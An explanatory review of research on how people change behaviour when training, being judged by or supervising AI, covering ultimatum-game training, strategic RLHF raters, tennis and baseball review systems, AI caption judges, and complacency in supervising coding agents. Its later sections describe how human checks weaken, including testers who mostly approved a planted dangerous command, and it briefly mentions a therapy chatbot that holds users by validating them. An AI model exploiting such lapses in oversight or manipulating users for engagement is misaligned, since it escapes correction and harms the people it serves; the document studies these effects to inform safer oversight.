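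Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them only 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same pattern in five experiments. The researchers also invited participants back and told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time. People who had previously trained an AI still rejected more unfair offers, which the researchers interpret as a habit. If so, collecting training data can change how the people who supply it behave, even after collection stops.

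It is less clear whether these people were trying to teach the AI. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that the setting may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought about future consequences. Another possible explanation is that the webcam icon made people feel watched, which studies of AI evaluation show can affect behaviour by itself.

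A follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), reversed the financial incentive by having the AI learn to respond to offers instead of making them. Someone training an AI that would later respond to their own offers could gain twice by accepting every offer, because they would get money now and teach the AI to accept low offers later. Yet across three experiments, people still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation. A selfish long-term plan is therefore unlikely to explain the earlier results, but it remains difficult to distinguish a sincere wish to teach fairness from an automatic dislike of unfairness.

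### Why such data misstate preferences

In the music experiment, researchers assigned listeners to groups at random and drew the songs from the same collection. Yet listeners who thought ratings counted rated songs as if they had much stronger opinions than those who thought listening time counted. The ratings partly reflected what people thought the algorithm would do with them, so a platform that treats every like as a measure of enjoyment would misread the results.

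People's responses to each action, described by *h* earlier, depend on the policy they believe they are facing, whether or not that belief is correct. Cen and colleagues changed behaviour substantially without changing the algorithm.

Old data can therefore be a poor guide to how a new algorithm would perform. For example, Cen and colleagues found weak evidence that people who thought ratings counted varied their listening times less from song to song. If this effect is real, listening times recorded under an algorithm that learns from ratings contain less information about taste than they would if people knew that listening time mattered. A platform that used these records to decide whether to switch to an algorithm that learns from listening time might underestimate the benefit.

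In the ultimatum game, people who think they are training an AI reject more offers. A developer who wants to predict how people respond to offers in ordinary life should not rely on their choices, which are a biased sample of normal behaviour. But a developer who wants an AI to make offers that people consider fair may learn more from this group, because they were trying to teach the AI and their choices may be closer to deliberate instructions. Whether the choices are "misstated" therefore depends on what the data are for. Even when people are trying to teach fairness, what one person teaches as fair may seem unfair to someone else.

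### When raters exaggerate

Conflicts arise when one system learns from several people who want different things. Suppose three raters each give a number from 0 to 10 for how cautious a chatbot should be, and the developer uses the average. If their true preferences are 3, 4 and 8, honest ratings average 5.

The third rater can do better by reporting 10, which raises the average to 17/3, or about 5.7, closer to 8. If the others anticipate this, they will exaggerate as well. The first reports 0, and the second, who wants a result of 4, reports 2.

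| | First rater | Second rater | Third rater | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Only the third exaggerates | 3 | 4 | 10 | 5.7 | 4 |
| All three act strategically | 0 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The last row is a Nash equilibrium under the averaging rule, and the second rater gets exactly what they want. But the reports are now a poor guide to what the raters want, and a developer who took them as sincere would think the raters disagree far more than they do.

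A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. The median rule is strategyproof here. With honest ratings the median is 4, and the third rater cannot raise it by reporting 10 instead of 8. The first rater cannot lower it by reporting 0 instead of 3. The bottom row has a median of 2 only because the second rater was responding to the averaging rule. Under the median rule, that rater would report 4 and get 4.

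The drawback of this protection is that the median ignores how far the other raters' preferences are from it. If each rater's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their preference, total dissatisfaction is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14 at the honest average of 5 and 1 + 0 + 16 = 17 at the median of 4. A rule that gave more weight to strong preferences would give all raters a reason to overstate theirs.

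*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods of training on human preferences are not strategyproof, and that a single strategic rater can push the result arbitrarily far from what is best for the group. It also proves that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method does *k* times worse than the best policy, where *k* is the number of raters.

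The proposed method estimates each rater's preferences separately and combines the estimates with a median, while allowing for uncertainty in the data. It is only approximately strategyproof, but in exchange its result approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and ratings grow, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. Developers would therefore not necessarily suffer the worst-case loss.

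None of this shows how often paid raters exaggerate. One rater among thousands has little influence and may not care about the outcome. But in the ultimatum experiments, participants gave up money while training an AI for strangers, which suggests that people may change their answers even when they have little to gain personally.

### Steering an algorithm that wants attention

Even people who know exactly what they want may have trouble teaching it to an algorithm, because their behaviour is inconsistent. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide deliberately whether to engage with something, but whose impulses determine how long they stay. The algorithm is designed to maximise the total time they spend.

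Suppose a tempting video holds someone for 30 minutes on average and a useful one for 10, but the person values the useful one more. If they always open both, an algorithm that maximises watch time will recommend the tempting one. To get the useful one recommended instead, they have to open the tempting one less than a third of the time. At exactly a third, the tempting video averages 30/3 = 10 minutes per recommendation, the same as the useful one.

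A person who refuses the tempting video gives up something they would have enjoyed. Suppose that video is worth 2 to them, the useful one is worth 3, and the algorithm switches to useful videos only after three refusals. They lose 3 × 2 = 6 by refusing, then gain only 3 − 2 = 1 from each useful video. Steering the algorithm is therefore worthwhile only for someone who expects to watch more than six videos after the switch.

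Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon, which can be long. Users who look further ahead than this can bring the recommendations into line with their interests. Users who don't are better off, by their own short-sighted measure, accepting what the algorithm offers, and the algorithm then achieves its objective. Aligning the recommendations is harder when other users sincerely prefer the tempting content, because the algorithm has to infer which kind of user it is serving.

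The same conflict can arise with a chatbot that earns money from each exchange. A long conversation may help a student, but an engineer wants a quick answer. Shirali also gives the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress.

One remedy in the model is a button that takes a little effort to press and has no direct benefit. People can press it to show disinterest without giving up what is in front of them. If the effort of each press counted as a loss of 0.1, and three presses informed the algorithm as well as three refusals did, the person in the example would lose 0.3 instead of 6, and one useful video would make up for it. The effort also makes the signal more believable, because someone happy with the recommendations has no reason to press the button.

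The model assumes that the algorithm is unusually good at understanding people: it knows how each type of user behaves and responds in the best way for its own objective. The model also assumes that users' intentions stay fixed during a session. Real users also have to guess what a button does. In the music experiment, a sentence about what the algorithm paid attention to changed how often people used the controls they already had.

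## How do people change when an AI checks or judges their work?

In what researchers call *algorithmic review*, a person decides first, without advice, and a system can then check the decision and reverse it. Tennis officials work this way when a computer can check their calls. Unlike people who steer a recommendation algorithm in the hope of gaining something, these officials mostly have something to lose, because the computer may overturn a call in front of the whole stadium.

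Estimating the value of an AI system that checks people's work by running it over old decisions and counting the mistakes it would have caught assumes that people will keep making the same mistakes once they know about the checks.

### Line calls with and without Hawk-Eye

Hawk-Eye uses cameras around a tennis court to reconstruct where the ball landed, with a reported average error of 3.6 mm. In 2006, professional tournaments began letting players use it to challenge officials' calls. After a challenge, a big screen shows the ball's path, and the call changes if the official was wrong. Players have two or three challenges per set and keep any that succeed, so they very rarely run out.

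Some tournaments had recorded Hawk-Eye data before players could challenge calls, so Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, could measure officials' mistakes both without review (109 men's singles matches) and with it (589 matches). To identify the officials' original calls, the researchers used challenge records, which showed the calls Hawk-Eye had overturned, and inferred other mistakes from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, the officials must have treated it as in. The researchers checked their inference rules against video of 43 matches.

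With review, officials called more close balls in:

- Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share that officials wrongly called in was 8.6 percentage points higher than without review, when it was about 25%.
- Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the share that officials wrongly called out was 4.1 points lower.

Each figure is imprecise on its own (p = 0.052 for the rise and 0.256 for the fall), but combining both sides of the line gives firmer evidence. Between 20 and 40 mm inside the line, mistaken "out" calls fell by 7.7 points, so the average fall over the first 40 mm was 5.9 points. The changes on the two sides therefore differ by 8.6 + 5.9 = 14.5 points (p = 0.034).

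Tournaments did not adopt review at random, and nearly all the matches without it were played earlier. When Almog and colleagues compared only events they had observed both with and without review, the difference shrank to 10.2 points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.152). However, a leading official from the period told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, and that training and assessment had stayed much the same.

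The change was gradual. The share of close balls that officials called in had been falling by about 0.6 percentage points a month before review was introduced, and it rose by about 0.6 points a month afterwards. The change also looked stronger in early rounds than from the quarter-finals on, when organisers can pick the best officials, although the researchers did not formally test that difference.

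### Why "in" became the safer call

A mistaken "in" call during a rally is simple to reverse because the ball was out, so the challenger wins the point. A mistaken "out" call is harder to correct because it stops the rally, which can't be restarted from the same position. The chair umpire has to judge whether the player facing the shot could have returned it, then award the point or order a replay, and players can dispute that ruling too.

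This difference could change officials' calls even if they saw the ball no better or worse than before. Suppose an official thinks a ball is in with probability *p*. A mistaken "in" call costs the official c_in in trouble and embarrassment, and a mistaken "out" call costs c_out. Calling the ball in has the lower expected cost if

(1 − p) × c_in < p × c_out, which means p > c_in/(c_in + c_out)

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the official calls a ball in when it is more likely in than out. If a mistaken "out" call is one and a half times as bad as a mistaken "in" call, the official needs only a 40% chance (1/2.5) that the ball was in, and so calls some balls in that were probably out.

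A wish to avoid reversals would not by itself explain the direction of the change, because it would have given officials reason to call more balls out. Under review, challenges corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls within 100 mm of the line, but only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls.

Officials also adjusted during matches. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, they called more of the later close balls in, and after it overturned an "in" call, they called fewer in. The response to each additional overturned "out" call was 8.9 percentage points larger than the response to each additional overturned "in" call (p = 0.032). Players choose which calls to challenge, so this isn't an experiment, but looking within matches avoids comparing different tournaments.

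Officials may also have learned from Hawk-Eye that they were calling too many balls out. Without review, they called "in" on only 42.8% of balls within 20 mm of the line, which fits research on how people misjudge the position of moving objects. With review, the figure was 49.0%. Almog and colleagues cannot separate the effect of learning from that of embarrassment or the awkward remedy.

### Whether officials became less careful

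Almog and colleagues found no overall evidence that workers pay less attention when they know a system will catch their mistakes. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, tennis umpires' initial error rate was about 14% without review and 1.1 percentage points lower with it (standard error 0.8), so there may have been no change. Summaries of an earlier version of the study describe an overall fall in errors, but the November 2026 version does not support that.

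The average combines quite different results for serves and other shots. The table gives the estimated change in the error rate in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Distance from the line | Serves | Other shots |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 mm | +7.3 (2.1) | −3.1 (3.2) |
| 20–100 mm | −1.7 (0.9) | −2.0 (0.9) |
| All under 100 mm | 0.0 (0.9) | −2.3 (1.2) |

Serves averaged 150 km/h and other shots 83 km/h. Almog and colleagues suggest that officials may have taken more care under review, which would help more with slower balls. On the closest serves, extra care may make little difference, so the main effect would be the shift towards calling balls "in". The rise in errors on those serves also suggests that learning isn't the whole explanation, since officials who had only corrected a bias should have become more accurate.

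### What the fixed-decision calculation misses

Almog and colleagues then worked out how much an organisation should be willing to pay for review. They compared two calculations. One holds human decisions fixed by applying review to the mistakes officials made without it. The other uses the mistakes officials made with review in place. In both, the errors left at the end are

remaining errors = initial errors × (1 − share corrected)

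The figures below are for every 100 calls within 100 mm of the line.

| | Mistaken "in" calls | Mistaken "out" calls |
|---|---|---|
| Initial errors without review | 5.61 | 8.28 |
| Initial errors with review | 6.19 | 6.27 |
| Share corrected | 33.8% | 21.6% |
| Remaining errors if decisions stay fixed | 3.71 | 6.49 |
| Remaining errors with actual decisions | 4.10 | 4.92 |

Without review, officials made 13.88 errors per 100 calls. If they had made the same decisions under review, the rate would have fallen to 10.20, a reduction of 3.68. They changed their decisions, and it fell to 9.02, a reduction of 4.86. If every error does the same harm and corrections cost nothing, review is worth 4.86/3.68 = 1.32 times as much as it would have been had decisions stayed the same, which would justify spending about 32% more on it.

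Hawk-Eye corrected 3.45 errors per 100 calls, fewer than the 3.68 in the calculation that assumed officials' decisions would stay the same, because officials made fewer mistakes for it to correct. A manager who judged the system by its number of corrections would wrongly think that it had fallen short.

Compared with the fixed-decision calculation, the officials' actual decisions leave 0.39 more mistaken "in" calls and 1.57 fewer mistaken "out" calls. The comparison therefore reverses if a remaining mistaken "in" call does more than roughly four times (1.57/0.39) as much harm as a remaining mistaken "out" call.

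Almog and colleagues illustrate this with a review system priced at $50,000 a week for one court. With 625 close calls a week, that comes to $80 per call. Suppose a mistaken "out" call costs the organisation $400 and a mistaken "in" call $4,000. If officials made the same decisions with review as without it, review would save about $83 per call and be worth buying. With the decisions they actually make under review, it saves about $74 per call, which is less than its price.

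Correcting an error can also be as burdensome as the error itself. Correction then gains nothing, and review has zero value in the fixed-decision calculation. Review could still be worthwhile, because officials made about 1.4 fewer initial errors per 100 calls with review in place.

These inputs are error rates that have not been adjusted for differences between matches. The 32% depends on a fall in initial errors that is not statistically significant after adjustment, so it is best read as an illustration. The calculation also assumes that players keep challenging the same share of mistakes, but they might challenge "in" calls more often if they noticed that officials had come to favour them.

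### Balls and strikes

In baseball, when the batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passes through an imaginary zone above home plate and a ball if it misses. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players appeal these calls to its Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS). Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4,114,256 called pitches from 2015 to August 2026. They also studied 8,447 challenges from 2026, of which 53.6% succeeded. For each edge of the zone, they modelled the probability that an umpire calls a strike as

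P(strike) = 1/(1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

Here *d* is how many inches inside the edge of the strike zone the pitch passes, and is negative for pitches outside. The umpire's own boundary lies α inches outside the edge. If α is 1, the umpire calls strikes on half of the pitches that pass one inch outside. σ measures how gradually calls change from balls to strikes, so an umpire who can tell close pitches apart has a small σ.

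In 2026, umpires' boundaries moved inwards, towards the automated zone, by more than the trend since 2015 predicted, except at the top edge, which stayed within the predicted range. Umpires had been getting more precise for years, and σ stayed close to that trend. As in tennis, officials changed where they drew the line, but there was little sign that review had made them better at judging close cases.

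Among standard fastballs near an edge of the strike zone, umpires called an average of 41.9% of pitches outside the zone strikes from 2015 to 2025, but only 25.0% in 2026. The share of pitches inside the zone that they called balls barely changed, from 15.3% to 15.4%. For changeups, a slower pitch, errors outside the zone halved, but the share of pitches inside it that umpires wrongly called balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%. Star batters had generally had a smaller zone than other batters, and that advantage shrank.

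Individual reversals had a brief effect. When ABS changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's boundary at that edge moved outwards for the rest of the game, compared with games in which ABS upheld a similar call (p = 0.014). When it changed a strike to a ball, the boundary seemed to move inwards, but this could have been chance (p = 0.145). Lee and colleagues detected neither effect at the start of the umpire's next game, although effects too small to detect may have lasted.

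The league also adopted a new definition of the strike zone in 2026. Lee and colleagues measured every season against the same zone and adjusted for changes in the official one. But the new definition and the challenges took effect at the same time for every umpire, so both may have contributed to the season-wide shift.

### Who is likely to challenge

When a call was wrong by one to three inches, the fielding side, which benefits from strikes, challenged it about 31% to 65% of the time. The batting side, which benefits from balls, did so about 19% to 30% of the time. Blum (2026), in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, reports that catchers were also far more successful than batters in their challenges over the full season.

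Umpires called a smaller strike zone, even though a wrongly called ball was more likely to be challenged than a wrongly called strike. That difference on its own would encourage them to call more strikes. One likely reason the zone shrank is that their old zone extended beyond the automated one, especially at the bottom and outside edges, so ABS would now reverse many of the strikes they usually called.

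The pressure from challenges can also be unequal within a game, for instance if one team has used up its challenges and the other has not. Almog and colleagues cite *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that such an imbalance can shift umpires' thresholds within games. These shifts help to separate the effect of review from that of the new strike zone, because the zone's official definition doesn't change between innings.

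Teams also had to learn which calls to challenge. By one estimate that Blum cites, the Cincinnati Reds gained 16.8 runs from challenges over the season, while Cleveland lost 13.4. If teams get better at choosing, umpires' risk of being overturned will change even if ABS stays the same.

### Effects of any kind of review

Neither the tennis study nor the baseball study compares an algorithm with a human reviewer. Almog and colleagues acknowledge that officials might have responded the same way to any review, although no person could check line calls as quickly and accurately as Hawk-Eye.

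Umpires also responded to scrutiny before anyone could challenge their calls. The University of Texas at Austin's *Batter out* (2007) describes an analysis of every major league pitch from 2004 to 2006. Umpires were more likely to call strikes for pitchers of their own race or ethnicity. This bias shrank in ballparks with electronic monitoring. It also shrank at well-attended games and when the next call could end the batter's turn. Lee and colleagues mention similar findings that video review by human officials reduced some of the bias towards home teams in football.

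A minor league test in 2026 offers a way to distinguish the effect of review from that of a new rule. It concerned checked swings, in which the batter starts to swing and tries to stop. Umpires in two leagues used the same new definition of a swing, based on the angle of the bat, but only batters in the Pacific Coast League could appeal to ABS. KSL's *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts?* gives the share of swings that missed:

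| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Coast League, with appeals | 25.3% | 24.1% |
| International League, without appeals | 23.0% | 22.9% |

The new definition alone seems to have made little difference. Reversals were also too rare to explain the fall. Batters appealed 0.25 calls per game and won 55.5% of the time, or about one reversal every seven games. A game has well over 100 swings, so a fall of 1.2 points means more than one fewer miss per game. Umpires may have become more reluctant to rule that a batter had swung. But batters and pitchers may have changed too, and a comparison of two leagues cannot rule out other differences between them.

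People in ordinary workplaces also respond strategically to monitoring. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) discusses a field experiment in call centres by Nagin and others, which found that some employees behaved like "rational cheaters", weighing what they could gain against the chance of getting caught. It also cites an experiment by Dickinson and Villeval in which monitoring reduced effort once it passed a certain level. This fits an older argument that close supervision can weaken people's own motivation to work well.

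Workers may adapt even when they don't know how a system rates them. In research by Rahman, cited by Lee and colleagues, some people who faced opaque algorithmic ratings experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others cut back their activity on the platform. Lee and colleagues also cite a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability, or having to justify decisions, can reduce or increase bias depending on the circumstances.

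### An AI judge compared with a human one

To find out what difference an AI reviewer makes, researchers have to change only the reviewer. *When an AI Judges Your Work* reports a November 2024 experiment that did this. The researchers paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures of everyday scenes. They told 103 people that a human would judge the captions and 105 that ChatGPT would. Neither group knew about the other.

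Both groups received the same instructions and criteria, which were that captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. Each caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its picture. Because the bonus depended on rank, expecting a more lenient judge gave people no reason to change their effort. Afterwards, ChatGPT and human graders each marked all the captions out of 9.

| | Human judge expected | AI judge expected |
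|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average mark from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average mark from human graders | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected an AI judge wrote longer captions in less time. They also pasted text about twice as often, which suggests that they used more outside tools. When the researchers separated captions with pasted text from those without, the difference in time disappeared, but the difference in length remained.

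Quality is harder to assess, because ChatGPT gave higher marks to the captions written for a human judge, while the human graders gave slightly higher marks to those written for an AI. Length explains much of this disagreement. An extra 100 characters raised the human graders' marks by about 1 point and ChatGPT's by about 0.5. The captions written for an AI were 22 characters longer, so length alone should have raised their marks by about 0.22 points with humans and 0.11 with ChatGPT. Their marks were actually 0.10 higher with humans and 0.27 lower with ChatGPT. At equal length, they would therefore have scored about 0.12 lower with humans and 0.38 lower with ChatGPT. The researchers' own estimates, which also control for length, put the drop in quality at 12% to 21% of a standard deviation.

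This matters to a firm that pays by the word, or whose readers have little time, because it gets less for its money. A firm that wants captions people rate highly may lose nothing, since the human graders gave the longer ones slightly better marks. Captions with pasted text tended to be better, so outside tools do not explain the lower quality. It may be partly because people care more about a human's opinion. Those with a human judge said a high score would make them happier (4.41 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.09 for those with an AI judge).

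Marking every caption with ChatGPT cost $11.67, plus a day's work to write and run the program, while using three graduate students cost $6,480. But a firm that compared only these costs would repeat the fixed-decision calculation by assuming that people write the same captions for either judge.

### Applicants who present themselves differently

People also adjust how they describe themselves. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report an *AI assessment effect*, in which applicants who expect an AI to assess them present themselves as more analytical than those who expect a human. The tennis study cites Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, who found that job seekers change how they apply when they expect an AI rather than a person to assess them.

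Applicants can only guess which qualities an AI will score highly, much as the people in Nairobi who did not see the payment formula guessed which phone habits it rewarded. A wrong guess could hurt a good candidate. Someone whose strength is working with people might play it down when the system would have scored it highly.

Old data can mislead employers for the same reason as in the music experiment. A hiring model trained on applications people wrote for human recruiters may overrate applicants who stress their analytical side only because they expect an AI to assess them.

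## How does people's supervision of AI change with experience?

Each time an AI's output is correct, the people checking it have a reason to look less closely at the next one, whereas tennis and baseball officials had a reason to stay careful because a system might overturn their calls.

### When checking stops being worthwhile

Suppose that checking an output costs a supervisor *c* in time and effort, and that missing an error costs *L*. If the supervisor believes that a share *p* of outputs contain errors, and a check always finds them, checking is worthwhile while

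pL > c

With c = 1 and L = 100, the supervisor checks only while they believe that more than 1% of outputs contain errors.

The supervisor's belief about how often the AI makes errors comes from the AI's record. One standard way to estimate a rate from a short record is (errors found + 1)/(outputs checked + 2). After 98 checks without an error, the estimate is 1/100, which is low enough that the supervisor stops checking. This can happen because the record has grown, even if the AI and the supervisor's rule for when to check stay the same. A developer who measured how many errors the supervisor caught in the first week would therefore overestimate how many the supervisor will catch later.

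The supervisor can also stop checking too early. If the true error rate is 2%, about 14% of supervisors will see no error in their first 98 checks (0.98^98) and stop. This saves them 1 per output but loses them 2 on average through errors. They may not find out for a long time, because without checking they learn about errors only if the damage comes to light some other way. Their estimate of the error rate stays at 1% even if a later version of the AI gets 5% of outputs wrong.

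Rare errors can also become more serious without becoming more common. Suppose the AI gains access to a live customer database, so that a missed error now costs 1,000. Checking is then worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.1%. A supervisor who believes that *p* is 0.5%, but still assumes an error costs 100, won't check, although checking would prevent an average loss of 5 per output.

A better AI can even let more errors through. Suppose that checks catch 90% of errors, so checking is worthwhile while 0.9pL > c.

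| | AI with 2% errors | AI with 0.9% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from a check | 1.8, so the supervisor checks | 0.81, so the supervisor doesn't |
| Errors that get through, per 1,000 outputs | 2 | 9 |
| Supervisor's cost per output | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 0.9 |

The supervisor is right to prefer the second AI if they suffer all the harm from a missed error. But if each missed error does 1,000 worth of harm, mostly to other people, the total loss per output is 3 with the first AI and 9 with the second.

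*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people who can either follow an AI's advice or solve a problem themselves. Even when they know exactly how accurate both options are, they will sometimes follow the AI although their own answer would be more reliable, because the gain in accuracy isn't worth the effort.

### Automation complacency

Psychologists and engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. One of Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" is that automating routine work leaves people to supervise the automation while taking away the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later research found that reliable automation encourages *complacency*, meaning people monitor it less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites findings that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and that busy people monitor automation less closely.

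More recent studies have looked at AI that gives advice or produces finished work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, which found that workers often put in less effort as AI tools improve, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel". The checking model predicts this, but it doesn't predict that people will rely on an AI that is usually wrong, as they sometimes do. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to mostly wrong AI advice almost stopped answering "I don't know". When nothing depended on accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, and felt more confident.

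In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software by itself. Each person completed six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. On one task in each round, the agent's code was correct. On another, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and on the third, it contained a hidden error but still passed the checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

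People fixed the hidden error in 10 of 36 tasks (27.8%) in the first round. They then saw how well their solutions had worked, and in the second round they fixed it in 18 of 35 (51.4%). Practice may explain part of the improvement, because everyone saw their results and no group went without them for comparison.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long:

- When the hidden error came in the very next task, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%).
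- When they had one correct task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%).

The second figure comes from only six people. Some tasks were also much harder than others, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for this. If the difference is real, people's attention fell much faster than the evidence justified. By the formula above, a supervisor whose first task failed would estimate the error rate at 67%, and a correct second task would lower the estimate only to 50%. Both estimates are far above any sensible threshold for checking. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle in a developer who becomes cautious after errors and relaxes as the assistant proves reliable again.

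People were usually confident in their solutions even when they had missed a hidden error, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where one got through. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed the error. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Better programmers fixed more errors, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than infrequent users. In earlier interviews for the same project, one user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

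### Approvals and interruptions

Until recently, Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could also let it approve every action automatically and interrupt it if they saw a problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how new and experienced users supervised it:

| | New users | Experienced users |
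|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted | about 5% | about 9% |

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that automatic approval passes 40% at roughly 750 sessions.

Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise AI agents, but in a different way. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Some evidence supports this. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the agent makes fewer mistakes, an equally careful supervisor has less to correct.

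But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of careful monitoring. A new user who refuses a command when the agent asks permission is supervising it without interrupting, so interruption rates don't measure the same thing for new and experienced users. People also interrupt for different reasons, including to give missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), and because they already had the help they needed (7%). The Decoder points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The comparison may also partly reflect who keeps using the product, since people who dislike supervising an agent this way may never reach 750 sessions.

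Supervision can also move to another stage of the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews by Dhanorkar and others that identified four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. A falling approval count measures none of these well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the approval rate as 93%. People seem to think more carefully about plans, which are rarer and affect more of the work, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found an error.

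A user who reads every request carefully would still approve 97% of them if 97% were harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. To measure attention, researchers need to know which requests should be refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

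This is the most direct evidence that approving requests one by one gives little protection, and that the protection weakens within a single session. But it may overstate the problem for people working on their own projects. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a bad command put nothing of theirs at risk, and the model predicts little checking when *L* is small. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check.

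### Months of reviewing an agent's code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over seven months as they decided whether to accept changes that coding agents submitted to open-source software. Each person reviewed at least ten changes, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The study divided each reviewer's history into tenths, from earliest to latest.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
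|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for revisions | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Only 52% of reviewers became more approving from the first half of their reviews to the second, while 28% became less approving and the rest did not change.

Approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. The agents' changes did not get smaller either. When Yu and colleagues separated the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date, experience accounted for nearly all of the rise in approval of the agents' changes, which counts against the explanation that the agents just improved over the year.

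Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: justified trust, a growing backlog, and habituation, in which people approve by reflex. They favour habituation because reviewers who approved more also commented less, and they argue that justified trust would have left the depth of inspection unchanged. But the checking model predicts that reviewers will inspect an agent's work less if they have good reason to trust it. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. Reviewers may have learned to give agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks, which would improve the code as they gained experience, regardless of the date. The data show that scrutiny fell, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of how many faults got through, so it is unclear whether scrutiny fell too far.

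### Do people notice when the model changes?

A model's good record is evidence about that model, so a supervisor should give the record less weight after an update. They can only do this if they know about the update.

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people can tell when an AI model has changed. They asked 252 people to identify faces in portraits from the American Civil War with the help of facial recognition. Each person searched for eight portraits, and for each search the website randomly picked one of two models released four years apart. After each search except the first, people judged whether the model was the same as in the previous one.

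People correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.87% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of answers when the model had changed and in 62% when it had not, so their impression of a change was not a useful sign of whether one had happened.

The number of results could have helped people tell the models apart. The older model returned 378 possible matches on average and the newer one 20, and the website showed the number for both searches. But people relied mostly on how accurate each search had seemed, and a harder portrait could make the same model look worse. Someone who uses one system every day for the same kind of task might be better at noticing a change, although they too could mistake a run of easy cases for an improvement in the system.

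In the checking model, supervisors who don't notice an update to the AI keep using the old value of *p*. If the new version is worse, they check too little until they notice its errors. If it is better, they may waste time on unnecessary checks.

### Do people lose the ability to work without AI?

A supervisor who is willing to check an AI's work also has to be able to spot errors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on.

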